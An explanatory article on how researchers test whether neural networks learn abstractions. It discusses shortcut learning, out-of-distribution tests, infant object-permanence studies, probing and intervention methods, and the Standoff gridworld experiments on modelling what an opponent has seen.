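# Whether neural networks learn abstractions from few training episodes

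## What it means to learn an abstraction, and what a passed test shows

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a label, a prediction or a move in a game. A training program sets the weights, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The program feeds the network examples and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the correct ones. A trained network generalises if it also gives correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. It is often unclear whether the network has learned a general rule or a collection of responses that happen to suit the kind of examples it was trained on.

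An abstraction is a distinction or rule that a network applies to cases that differ in every irrelevant respect, including cases unlike its training data. A network that has learned the abstraction "same shape" would put a pair of matching stars and a pair of matching blobs in the same class, whatever their size or colour, even if it was never trained on stars or blobs. This definition concerns what the network does, so the network need not be able to state the rule or store it in one identifiable place.

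Training for a network that plays a game or processes events as they unfold is naturally measured in episodes. An episode is one complete run of a scene, game level or trial, such as an attempt at a maze that ends at the exit or at the time limit. The amount of training is hard to compare across experiments because one episode may contain a dozen moves and another several hundred video frames.

### Occlusion as the running example

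Occlusion occurs when one object blocks the line of sight to another, hiding it without changing it. It makes a good test case because its rule is short and exact. An observer cannot see an object if and only if something opaque lies on the straight line between them. (For large objects the rule applies point by point, so a fence can hide a cow's legs and leave its back in view.) A network that has learned this abstraction should give the same answer when the colour of a wall, its place in the room or the nature of the object changes, provided that the change doesn't move the wall onto or off the line.

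The phrase "understanding occlusion" covers several separate abilities. One is recognising a partly covered object, such as the cow behind the fence. A network that labels photographs can do this from the visible half alone, without memory or any representation of the fence as something in front. Another is object permanence, which means treating an object as still existing, at a definite place, while it cannot be seen. This needs some record of the past, because the current image no longer contains the object. A third is knowing what another agent cannot see, which the gridworld game Standoff tests. The network may have the object in full view and still have to work out that a wall blocks the other agent's line of sight. Success at any one of these is weak evidence about the others, since a network could keep perfect track of a ball behind a screen but be unable to compute the view from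 the far side of the room.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data without using the intended abstraction and fails on some other cases. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term, and illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the locations instead of the shapes.

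At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favours shape, though a person would choose it out of habit. A network learns whichever rule its construction makes easy. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so each unit received every pixel separately, which made location easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Animals take shortcuts too. One group of rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they had appeared to be using subtle differences of colour, which rats see poorly.

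*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. Its simplest example uses strings of zeros and ones. The intended rule accepts a string if it consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Suppose that training covers every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a learner that prefers short descriptions may store those two strings and never count anything. This list classifies every training string correctly but wrongly rejects 000111. Real networks do not literally search for the shortest description, but many results suggest that training favours simple solutions. That preference usually helps, but the example shows how it can lead a network away from the abstraction. Training on longer strings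 may help, because the list has to grow while the counting rule stays the same length.

The string 000111 is a discriminating case, one where the abstraction and a given shortcut predict different answers. A star at the top left is another. Without such cases, even a perfect test score cannot distinguish the abstraction from the shortcut.

### Kinds of test

Behaviour on new cases is the most direct measure of abstraction, but "new" covers a wide range. A held-out test uses examples kept out of training, which may still come from the same distribution, that is, from the same process with the same frequencies. An out-of-distribution test uses scenarios that this process would not produce, or almost never. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of such tests for language systems, classifies them by what changes between training and test: the inputs, the answers,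 or both. For occlusion the change is in the inputs. The scenes differ and the rule that links scene to answer stays put. Four ways of splitting training from test, in rough order of how much a pass shows, are these:

| Split | Example with occlusion | What a pass can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out examples | Another scene from the same generator | Memory of individual scenes |
| New combinations of familiar factors | Red walls and green balls, both common in training but never together | Rules tied to particular pairings |
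| New values of a factor | A wall at a position that training never used | Rules tied to the training values |
| New kinds of scenario | A passing lorry, where training had only fixed walls | Rules tied to the look or layout of training scenes |

Results can differ greatly between the top and the bottom of the table. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, two copies of one network design learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One copy read the whole record of the calculation so far, and the other read only the current subproblem. On records up to the longest in training, 595 symbols, both were right at least 99.6% of the time. The copy that read everything fell to 79.0% on records up to a quarter longer, and to 14.2% on records between one and a half and two times the training length, not far above the 10% expected from guessing a single digit. At that length,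 the copy that read only the subproblem was still right 99.6% of the time. An ordinary held-out test would not have shown any difference between them.

Results on visual relations are similar. In one experiment in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on photographs, had to judge whether two outlines in a picture were the same. With all its weights trainable, the network reached 82.2% accuracy on held-out pictures of the training shapes but was close to chance on new shapes. In another experiment, networks learned to tell which of two polygons had more sides when the polygons had three to five sides, but performed at chance with six to ten. Human volunteers learned all these relations from relatively few examples and generalized them fully to the new figures.

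In the same work, a network asked whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed figure got about 74% right after full training and about 66% with two new kinds of figure. Follow-up tests indicated that the network was not using enclosure at all. Some other cue evidently carried over, in part, to the new figures, so a score above chance on an out-of-distribution test may not reflect even a weak grasp of the abstraction.

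The order in the table is therefore only a guide. A wholly new scene can't distinguish the rule from a shortcut that also gives the right answer there, while a modest change of position can if it makes the shortcut give the wrong answer. A failure is ambiguous too, because the network may lack the rule or may have it but be unable to recognise the unfamiliar lorry. The deeper weakness of behavioural tests is that many rules always fit the results of a finite number of them, and testers can only design cases to rule out the shortcuts they have thought of.

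### A worked example with ten walls

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer faces a row of ten positions where a wall may stand, and an object lies somewhere beyond the row. The network has to classify the object as "hidden" or "visible". Each training scene has either no wall or a wall with the object directly behind it, and the wall appears at only three of the ten positions. Suppose the network has learned either the line-of-sight rule or a stored list that gives "hidden" for the three trained wall arrangements and "visible" for everything else. Before any test, the tester gives the rule a probability of 0.2 and the list 0.8, because a list of three is easy to store.

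Now the tester puts the wall at a fourth position, with the object behind it. Allowing for occasional slips, the network gives the correct answer, "hidden", with probability 0.95 if it has the rule and 0.05 if it has the list. Suppose it answers correctly. By Bayes' theorem, which says how a probability should change in the light of evidence, the new probability of the rule is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83.

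After one correct answer, the tester has gone from doubtful to fairly confident. A wrong answer would have lowered the probability to about 0.01.

Next suppose that training had used 9 of the 10 positions. A list of nine is longer, so the tester might start with a probability of 0.6 for the rule. If the test uses one of the nine covered positions, both hypotheses give the correct answer with probability 0.95, so the likelihoods cancel and the probability of the rule stays at 0.6, however many such tests the network passes. The table also includes the case of a tester who picks one of the ten positions at random, as might happen in a carelessly designed benchmark.

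| Positions in training | Before the test | After a pass at a covered position | After a pass at a random position | After a pass at an uncovered position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Training diversity is the number of different values of a stated factor that the training data covers, not the number of examples it contains. In the example, more diversity raises the initial probability that the network has learned the abstraction. It also makes passing a randomly chosen test less informative, because the test nearly always uses a position from the training data. A tester who wants to learn something from the diversely trained network has to test the one position missing from that data.

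The calculation so far included only two candidates, but a third rule, "any wall hides everything", also fits the training data, because every training scene with a wall had the object behind it. The test at the fourth position doesn't count against this rule either, since the rule gives the correct answer there, "hidden". If the tester starts with probabilities of 0.2 for the line-of-sight rule, 0.6 for the list and 0.2 for the any-wall rule, the pass that earlier raised line of sight to 0.83 now leaves it level with the any-wall rule at about 0.46 each, with 0.07 for the list.

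A scene with a wall off the line of sight separates the line-of-sight rule from the any-wall rule, because the object is visible but a network using the any-wall rule would answer "hidden". If the network under test answers correctly, the probability of the line-of-sight rule rises back to 0.83 and that of the any-wall rule drops to 0.04. The list remains at 0.13, because its default answer, "visible", is correct in this scene. No single scene of this kind can exclude both shortcuts, since the list fails by calling hidden objects visible and the any-wall rule by calling visible objects hidden. A test of occlusion therefore needs both hidden and visible objects to check both directions of the "if and only if".

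### What counts as few

The wall example also shows why "learned from few examples" means little unless we say what is being counted. A training set could contain a million distinct episodes, each with a different object or starting point, and still have walls at only three positions. Such a set has many episodes but very few kinds of scenario, or values of the factor that matters. The list and the line-of-sight rule would still fit equally well after another million episodes with walls at those same positions.

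In the same-or-different experiment with AlexNet, the researchers generated 20,000 pictures and used 80% of them for training, in up to ten passes. This gave 16,000 distinct pictures and as many as 160,000 presentations, but all of the pictures came from only 20 shapes, varied in size and position. The number of shapes is arguably what bears on whether the network could learn sameness in general, and its failure on new shapes is less surprising given 20 training shapes than given 160,000 presentations.

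Video has no natural episodes, so researchers often count hours. The useful count is of unique hours, because a network may train on the same recording many times. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its training sets as a week of unique video. Repeated passes add no new scenes that could separate a rule from a shortcut, though they may change which one the network learns. Earlier training complicates all these counts. AlexNet had already learned from a large collection of photographs before it was shown its first pair of outlines, and the human volunteers who needed only a few examples had a lifetime of visual experience.

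### Violation of expectation

Object permanence is harder to test by question and answer, because many systems of interest cannot answer questions. Developmental psychologists had the same problem with infants. Jean Piaget found that babies do not search for a fully hidden toy until they are about nine months old, and concluded that younger babies treat an object out of sight as if it no longer exists. But a younger baby might also fail to search because it cannot yet plan to lift the cloth in order to grasp the toy. A violation-of-expectation test does not require any action. It compares surprise at a possible event with surprise at a matched impossible one. Researchers usually measure an infant's surprise by how long it looks at each event.

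The classic design is that of Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. A wooden screen, hinged to the floor, swung up and over like a drawbridge through 180 degrees. Twenty-one infants watched it until they grew bored, by the criterion that their looking time had fallen by half. Then the experimenters placed a yellow box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen rose 120 degrees, met the hidden box and came back. In the impossible event it went the full 180 degrees, through the space where the box stood, and returned to show the box intact. (A one-way mirror and a second, identical stage without a box made the trick work.)

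The impossible event repeated the swing that had bored the infants, while the possible event had a new, shorter one. Infants who simply preferred new movements and no longer took the hidden box into account should therefore have looked longer at the possible event, but the infants looked reliably longer at the impossible one. That result requires them to treat the box as still existing in its place behind the screen, and to expect that one solid thing cannot pass through another. To check whether the larger swing was simply more interesting to watch, the researchers showed another 22 infants the same movements with the box beside the screen's path, where nothing impossible happened. These infants had no overall preference. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the same preference for the impossible event at four and a half months, and at three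 and a half months among infants who had grown bored quickly.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) disputed this interpretation in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. They pointed out that infants who have not finished taking in an event sometimes prefer the familiar to the new. If that was true of the infants of 1985, they would have looked longer at the 180-degree swing because they had seen it before, whether or not a box was in the way. On this account, the drawbridge test could not distinguish a reaction to impossibility from a preference for the familiar. The new study therefore varied what the infants had grown used to. One group of 12 first watched the plain 180-degree swing, another watched the screen stop at the block, and a third watched it pass through the block. All 36 then saw each of these events and a 120-degree swing with no block. The same test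 event changed the swing for some groups but not for others, and likewise the presence of the block, so the study could estimate the effect of impossibility separately from the effects of these changes. Looking times followed familiarity and novelty, and impossibility made no difference. In a second experiment, infants who had had only three trials to get used to the screen were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than infants who had had seven.

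There is some evidence against this explanation. A preference for the familiar swing should also have appeared in the 1985 control group, but it did so only on the first pair of trials and only in infants who saw that swing first. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants. Unexpected events lengthened looking by 0.29 standard deviations and new sights by 0.24, a difference well within chance. The two effects also depended on different things. The response to unexpected events was smaller in studies of older infants, and the response to visual novelty was larger where infants had first watched until bored. There were some signs that small or negative results had gone unpublished, so the 0.29 figure may be a little high. Infants' surprise at impossible events therefore seems to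 be real and not just a response to visual novelty, although an average over many studies cannot settle what happened with the drawbridge.

The method can also be used on video models, with prediction error in place of looking time. The same difficulty arises because the two events must differ only in the violation. Otherwise, the error may measure how unusual the pictures are.

### Reading the internal code

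Researchers can record the activity of every unit in a network, which they cannot do with an infant's brain. The standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether a fact can be read from them. For example, one could record the activations for many scenes, label each scene "hidden" or "visible", and fit a probe that separates the two groups with a flat boundary. If the probe works on scenes it was not trained on, the activations contain information that distinguishes hidden from visible.

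Reading a category from a network's activity is weak evidence that the network has learned an abstraction, because a probe can often read arbitrary categories too. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and nearly all are arbitrary, such as grouping 1, 2, 5 and 8 together. A probe could read all 35 from the network's last hidden layer almost perfectly. With enough units, the activity for each digit has its own place in a high-dimensional space, and a flat boundary can separate almost any grouping.

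The researchers therefore proposed a stricter measure, cross-condition generalisation, in which the probe is trained on some conditions and tested on others. For parity, it might be trained to tell 1, 3 and 5 from 2, 4 and 6, then tested on 7 and 8. This succeeds only if the step from odd to even points in roughly the same direction whatever the digit. Of the 35 groupings, only parity and size, the two that the network had been trained to report, scored above chance. For occlusion, the equivalent would be a probe for "hidden" trained on scenes with brick walls and tested on scenes with curtains.

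In the main experiment of the same work, monkeys had to keep track of which of two unannounced sets of rules was in force. Shortly after each picture appeared, an ordinary probe could decode the current set of rules from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but the stricter cross-condition score there was at chance. Just before a picture appeared, cross-condition scores in all three brain areas were lower on trials that the monkey went on to get wrong, while the ordinary probe's accuracy did not differ reliably.

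Even so, a good cross-condition score shows only that a fact is present in a convenient form, not that the rest of the network uses it. The score also depends on which conditions the experimenter holds back. A probe trained on brick walls that works on curtains may still fail on lorries. A network may also be able to perform a task without an abstract code for it. The digit network's last layer would have supported any of the 35 groupings as an output, including the 33 that had no abstract form.

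### Intervening on the code

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the network and observing the effect. Suppose they think part of the network's activity represents whether a wall blocks the line of sight. They run the network on a scene with a clear line, replace that part of the activity with the same part from a scene where a wall blocks the view, and let the computation finish. If the network uses the line-of-sight rule, its answer should switch from "visible" to "hidden", and nothing else should change. The share of swaps that give the predicted result measures how well the rule describes the network's workings.

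Before any swap, researchers have to find the part of the network's activity that represents the variable. This is rarely a single unit, so they fit a mapping that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, one or more of which should correspond to "blocked". Most work allows only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the axes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test is uninformative without that limit. Under fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that no layer loses information about the input and that the network solves the task, some mapping will match any network perfectly to any algorithm for that task. A passed test can then reflect computation done by the mapping rather than by the network.

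Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that do not solve the task. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two friends gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. With a sufficiently flexible mapping, untrained models with random weights scored 100% on the test of whether they implement a sensible algorithm for the task. With a linear mapping, the score came close to perfect only once the model had been fully trained.

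Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition in favour of linear mappings into an argument. Nothing guarantees that networks store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that store sequences of symbols in a plainly non-linear form, but adds that no variable in a pretrained large language model was yet known to be stored non-linearly and also drive the output. The linear restriction is thus a reasonable bet for such models but less safe for others.

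Another safeguard is to test the mapping itself on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, it scored low on sentences with different names. The proof guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that a learned mapping will work on new inputs. For a "line is blocked" variable, the more convincing experiment would fit a linear mapping on scenes with walls at some positions and make the swaps in scenes with walls at other positions.

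## Knowing what an opponent cannot see: the Standoff gridworld

The Standoff gridworld copies an experiment on chimpanzees to test whether neural networks can work out what another agent cannot see. Psychologists treat this ability as part of theory of mind, which means reasoning about what others see, know, believe and want.

### Competitive feeding in chimpanzees

When two chimpanzees can both reach a piece of food, the dominant one almost always gets it. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on either side of a middle room. Both could look under partly raised doors, and see each other looking, while a person placed two pieces of food. Then the doors opened. In some trials, a small barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate. Subordinates went for that piece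 much more often than for a piece that both animals could see.

A subordinate could have done this by watching where the dominant was heading and going elsewhere. The researchers therefore gave the subordinate a small head start, which made it choose before the dominant entered.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether subordinate chimpanzees take account of what a dominant saw earlier, rather than what it can see now. A piece of fruit always lay on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth bags, so the scene at the moment of choice looked the same in every condition, and only the earlier events differed. Sometimes the dominant had watched the fruit go behind the bag, and sometimes its door had been shut. In the "misinformed" condition, it saw the fruit go behind one bag, and then the experimenters shut its door and moved the fruit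 behind the other. Nine subordinates, tested in 33 pairings, obtained more fruit when the dominant had missed the hiding or the move than when it had watched. Their success did not change reliably over the four sessions, which is evidence against their having learned what to do during the experiment. But when they had to choose between two hidden pieces, only one of which the dominant had seen hidden, they chose inconsistently. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition, not to a lack of understanding.

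The original finding also replicated only partly in the eight experiments of *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* Subordinates again ended up with more hidden than visible food, but they did not reliably choose the hidden piece. A subordinate can get the hidden piece without preferring it, simply because the dominant took the other one. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello did find the preference, but only in some room layouts, and suggested that the layout affects how intense the competition is.

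An animal that firmly prefers hidden food might be keeping track of what its rival has seen, or it might be following a rule such as "food is safe if I can't see the rival's eyes". In 2007 Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli called for a test that such superficial rules could not pass. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, in *Standoff* (2024), describe it as having three stages. The animal first learns, alone, to take the larger of two treats. It then meets a dominant rival that is fully informed and always goes for the larger treat, and learns to take the smaller one. Finally it faces eight or more new tasks in which the rival may have missed some of what happened. Many of these tasks form pairs in which the same thing happens to the food but the rival watches only once. A superficial rule may be enough to pass any one task, but an animal with no model of the rival's beliefs would be very unlikely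 to pass them all unless it had practised them.

### Earlier artificial agents

Before Standoff, the best-known network for modelling other agents was ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues presented in 2018. It learned to predict agents' behaviour from observations of them moving about a gridworld, a game world made of square tiles. After training on many kinds of agent, it could predict the behaviour of a new one from only a few observations. ToMnet received the whole grid as input and took no part in the game. According to Michelson and colleagues, it worked well only when the test cases resembled the training cases.

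Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a subordinate agent that had to act on what a dominant agent could see. The subordinate gained 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant's view and lost 1,000 for eating food within it. To tell the two cases apart, it had to combine the dominant's position, the direction the dominant faced and the food's position. It learned to do this in simple tests. Training lasted 20 million time steps, with at most 100 steps per episode, so there were at least 200,000 episodes. There were somewhat more than 20,000 starting layouts, so the agent probably met a typical layout several times. Food was out of sight when it was behind the dominant, and nothing stood between the two, so the agent could succeed without learning anything about walls.

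### How Standoff works

In Standoff, a player and an opponent face each other across five boxes on an 8×8 grid. A large treat and a small treat go into boxes one after the other, and either may then move to another box. Each treat is visible only for a moment as it arrives. The player sees every event, but opaque tiles sometimes block the opponent's view. Then both are free to go to a box. The opponent starts closer and would reach any box first, so the player should choose the best treat that the opponent is not about to take.

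The opponent is a short program whose "beliefs" are a record of where it last saw each treat. It goes to where it last saw the large treat, or the small treat if it has never seen the large one. If it has seen neither, it picks the nearest box. The record does not change while the opponent's view is blocked.

The network under test receives five snapshots of the scene and names one of the five boxes, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. It does not steer the player. Each snapshot lists the properties of every nearby tile in separate channels, one of which marks whether the tile is opaque. Because the input already shows which tiles block vision, the network has to learn how a blocked view affects the opponent's later choice. It does not have to work out lines of sight to individual boxes either, because the wall hides all the boxes from the opponent or none. Standoff therefore tests whether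 a network can connect what an opponent has seen to what it knows, more than whether the network can work out what the opponent can see.

Michelson and colleagues generated the trials by enumeration. They varied how many placements and moves the opponent could see, how many moves there were, which treat came first and several similar attributes, which gave 296 distinct orderings of events. With every permitted timing and choice of boxes, and with the opponent present or absent, the total came to 47,040 trials. On average about 79 trials with an opponent share the same ordering, and the same number without one. The trials fall into 18 regimes. The opponent may be right about the place of a treat, be wrong about it or have no belief about it, which gives nine combinations for the two treats, and each combination occurs with and without an opponent. (Where there is no opponent, the label describes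 what one would have known.)

One of the hardest kinds of trial involves a false belief. If the boxes are numbered from 1 to 5, it might run like this:

| Event | Opponent's view | Actual contents | Opponent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large treat goes into box 2 | Blocked | Large in 2 | Nothing |
| The small treat goes into box 4 | Clear | Large in 2, small in 4 | Small in 4 |
| The treats change places | Blocked | Small in 2, large in 4 | Small in 4 |
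| Both agents are released | Clear | Small in 2, large in 4 | Small in 4 |

The opponent goes to box 4 for the small treat, the only one it has seen, and gets the large one by accident. The player should therefore take the small treat from box 2. A player that followed the rule "take the large treat if the opponent did not see it placed" would go to box 4 and lose the race.

The rule "take the small treat whenever an opponent is present" happens to give the right answer here, but it fails if the trial changes slightly. Suppose that in the third event the small treat moves alone, unseen by the opponent, from box 4 to box 5. The opponent still goes to box 4, which is now empty, so the player can take the large treat in box 2. The opponent has the same beliefs in both versions, and therefore the same regime (no belief about the large treat and a false one about the small). To get both versions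 right, a network has to compare the opponent's beliefs with the actual contents of the boxes.

### What carried over from one regime to another

Michelson and colleagues trained a convolutional LSTM, a small network that applies the same filters across the grid and carries information from one snapshot to the next. For each training set, they trained three copies from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

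In their first experiment, Michelson and colleagues trained networks on all the trials, only those with an opponent, or only those without one. The networks reached at least 97% accuracy on the regimes in their training set, so the network design can handle the task. This result doesn't show whether they learned a rule or memorized the trials, because a network trained on everything has seen every ordering of events. The researchers had no reason to expect such training to produce general rules and included it mainly to check that the network could fit the data. Many of the remaining errors concerned the treats more than the opponent. The networks trained with opponents did worst when the two treats swapped places twice and ended up where they had started.

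In the second experiment, each network trained on a single regime. Again it did well on its own regime. On other regimes, it tended to do well when the best choice was the same size of treat as in training, and badly otherwise. Networks trained on one regime without an opponent did well in two regimes where an opponent had a false belief about the large treat. In at least one of those two regimes, the player should always take the large treat, which is also the right policy for a player alone. A tester who had used only those false-belief trials might have concluded that the networks understood false beliefs.

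More surprisingly, most networks trained on one regime with no opponent did poorly on the other no-opponent regimes, even though the right answer is always the box with the large treat. These regimes differ in how the treats move and when the wall appears, so the networks had apparently not learned to follow a treat through an unfamiliar sequence of events. A low score on a trial with an opponent may have the same cause and is therefore weak evidence about theory of mind in particular.

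The number of trials does not explain which regimes transferred well. The opponent-absent regime just mentioned had only 1,740 trials, fewer than the average of 2,613, but its trials contained more moves than usual. More varied movement may have forced the network to follow the treats properly. This can't fully explain the result, because the matching regime with an opponent had the same moves and transferred quite differently. Michelson and colleagues could not explain the difference.

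They also checked whether the networks shared a difficulty with the chimpanzees in the 2001 study, which had failed when the dominant knew about only one of two hidden pieces of food. If so, training on opponents whose knowledge of the two treats differed should have transferred well to opponents whose knowledge of both was the same, and the reverse should have transferred less well. The reverse transferred better, by 10.2 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation across pairs of regimes was 21.3 points, so there was hardly a regular pattern in either direction.

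The third experiment came closest to the stages Penn and Povinelli had proposed. Each training set contained every opponent-absent trial plus a single regime with an opponent. In the version most like the chimpanzees' preparation, that opponent knew where both treats were. The networks could see every pattern of movement in training, so unfamiliar sequences were much less of a problem, but they still did not generalise well to any regime whose opponent was uninformed or misinformed. Across all nine training sets, accuracy was generally near perfect when the best treat size was the same as in training and low otherwise.

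This failure is weaker evidence against the network than it seems, because the training data in the version with the informed opponent fit a very short rule: take the large treat when alone and the small one when an opponent is present. In no trial did an opponent miss something and act on its ignorance, so the network could not have learned from the data whether the opponent acts on what it has seen or always knows everything. Chimpanzees take the test after a lifetime of dealing with other chimpanzees. Michelson and colleagues list object permanence, social hierarchy and an understanding of gaze among the prior knowledge that competitive feeding assumes, and the network began with none of it.

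They also tried a broader training set, with opponents that were right about both treats, wrong about both or ignorant of both, along with the same regimes without an opponent. No opponent's knowledge differed between the two treats. Here too, the networks did well on the regimes they had trained on, and their success on other regimes varied with the size of the best treat.

The false-belief trial in the table comes from the hardest regime, on which networks trained on other regimes all did poorly. In 34.5% of this regime's trials, the opponent chooses the best box by accident, compared with 20% or less in every other regime. A network that always took the large treat would therefore be wrong in about a third of the trials, and one that always took the small treat would be wrong in most of the rest. Neither strategy is much use here, though both worked well in other regimes.

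### Narrow training that was not brief

The networks saw few kinds of trial, but they saw them often. Every training run used 5,000 batches of 256 trials, or 1.28 million presentations, whatever the size of the training set. Dividing by the number of distinct trials gives the average exposure:

| Training set | Distinct trials | Presentations per trial |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 47,040 | 27 |
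| All without an opponent, plus one average regime with one | about 26,130 | 49 |
| One average regime | 2,613 | 490 |
| The regime with 1,740 trials | 1,740 | 736 |

A network that trains on one regime thus sees each trial about 18 times as often as a network that trains on everything, so its failure on other regimes is unlikely to come from too little practice. Standoff shows what a network may fail to learn from thousands of distinct episodes from one kind of situation, each repeated hundreds of times. It provides little evidence about learning from a handful of episodes.

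### Replacing one rule at a time

When a network trained as a single block fails, researchers cannot tell which part of the problem caused the failure. *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) therefore presents a rule-based solution to Standoff, divided into modules. For the player, separate modules find the treats in each snapshot, detect when the view is clear, work out where the treats have ended up and choose a box. A parallel set does the same for the opponent, and another module detects whether an opponent is present. With every rule in place, the system made no mistakes.

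The researchers then replaced selected modules with small neural networks and left the rest as rules. They trained these networks only on whether the whole system named the right box, with no separate training for each module's task. The trials came in four groups of increasing difficulty: no opponent, a fully informed opponent, an opponent with simple gaps in its knowledge, and all other cases, including every false belief. Each successive training set added one group to the previous set.

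The modules that found treats for the player and registered the player's own view worked on all four groups even after training without any opponent. The module for the opponent's view was the weakest. With this module trained on any of the three narrower sets and all the others following correct rules, the system chose correctly in only 40% to 52% of the hardest trials, so this module accounted for the whole loss. The modules for the treats the opponent had seen and for its resulting beliefs generalized to the hardest trials once training included opponents with simple gaps in their knowledge.

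Michelson and colleagues take this to confirm that seeing from another's position is a central difficulty. But the comparison with the player's own view is not quite fair. Nothing ever blocks the player's view, so a module that always outputs "clear" is always right. The same output is also right for the opponent's view as long as every opponent in training is fully informed. The module has to respond to the wall only in the harder groups.

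Even then, the module only has to report whether the wall is up at each of the five time steps. It may struggle because it takes in all five steps through one layer of weights, and nothing in that design makes it treat a wall at the fourth step like a wall at the second. If the training trials don't make the fourth step matter, the module may learn nothing about it. Michelson and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks or transformers would be better suited to sequences. Generalisation may not be the only problem. After training on all four groups, nearly every module reached over 98% accuracy on validation trials, but the module for the opponent's perception did not fully master all the groups in any run.

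The researchers trained each version twenty times and reported the three runs with the lowest error on validation trials, which came from the same distribution as the training data. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a version can generalise once it has learned its training task. But a shortcut that fits the training data would pass this selection as easily as the intended rule, and some of the seventeen discarded runs may have generalised better. The small spread among the three reported runs is also weak evidence of how much all twenty varied.

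If the player's modules generalise well, one remedy is to use them for the opponent too. This resembles simulation theory in psychology, which holds that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place. Michelson and colleagues made pairs of modules share weights. They trained the shared weights on both roles in one version and only on the player's own experience in another. Neither version generalised better than separate modules at finding treats or forming beliefs. Training on both roles helped only slightly with choosing a box and with the performance of all the modules together.

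The player never misses anything, so its experience may contain too little to share. The researchers therefore hid random snapshots from the player during training, raising the chance of hiding each one from zero to a half, and had it combine the conflicting beliefs that resulted. This improved the shared treat-finding module but did not consistently help elsewhere, and no version did reliably well on the hardest trials.

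### Looking for the opponent's beliefs inside a network

All these results are based on which boxes the networks chose. In 2024 Michelson and colleagues proposed also looking inside the networks for representations of belief. The usefulness of such a probe would depend on what it was trained to detect. The input shows almost directly whether the opponent's view is blocked, so a probe could detect this even in a network that doesn't use the information. The box where the opponent falsely expects a treat would be a better target, because the last snapshot may contain no trace of it. A strict test would train the probe on trials where the treats stay put and evaluate it on trials where they move.

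The same group's one-page abstract of 2025, *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks*, mentions an analysis of how different designs process the relevant information but reports no findings from it. Studies of other game-playing agents come fairly close to such an analysis. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Trained on activity from 3,000 episodes, the probes could read the agent's own plans for where to step and which way to push the boxes. A blog post that builds on this work, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a probe that read a partner's hidden intention from an agent in a grid of nine by seven tiles. The method failed in the more complicated cooking game Overcooked, which the post attributes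 to a mismatch in network design. The probe also read an intention rather than a belief, and an agent can often infer a partner's intention from movement without considering what the partner has seen.

Researchers have found representations of belief in much larger models trained on text or video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes trained on a video-and-language model could read a character's belief from many of its attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar probes for two language models that read stories about false beliefs. Pushing the models' activity in the direction found by a probe changed their answers, even on tasks not used to train the probe, so the models seem to use this information. The survey also reports that the representation of what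 the all-knowing reader knows was fairly stable, while the representation of a character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, an asymmetry that recalls the modular experiments.

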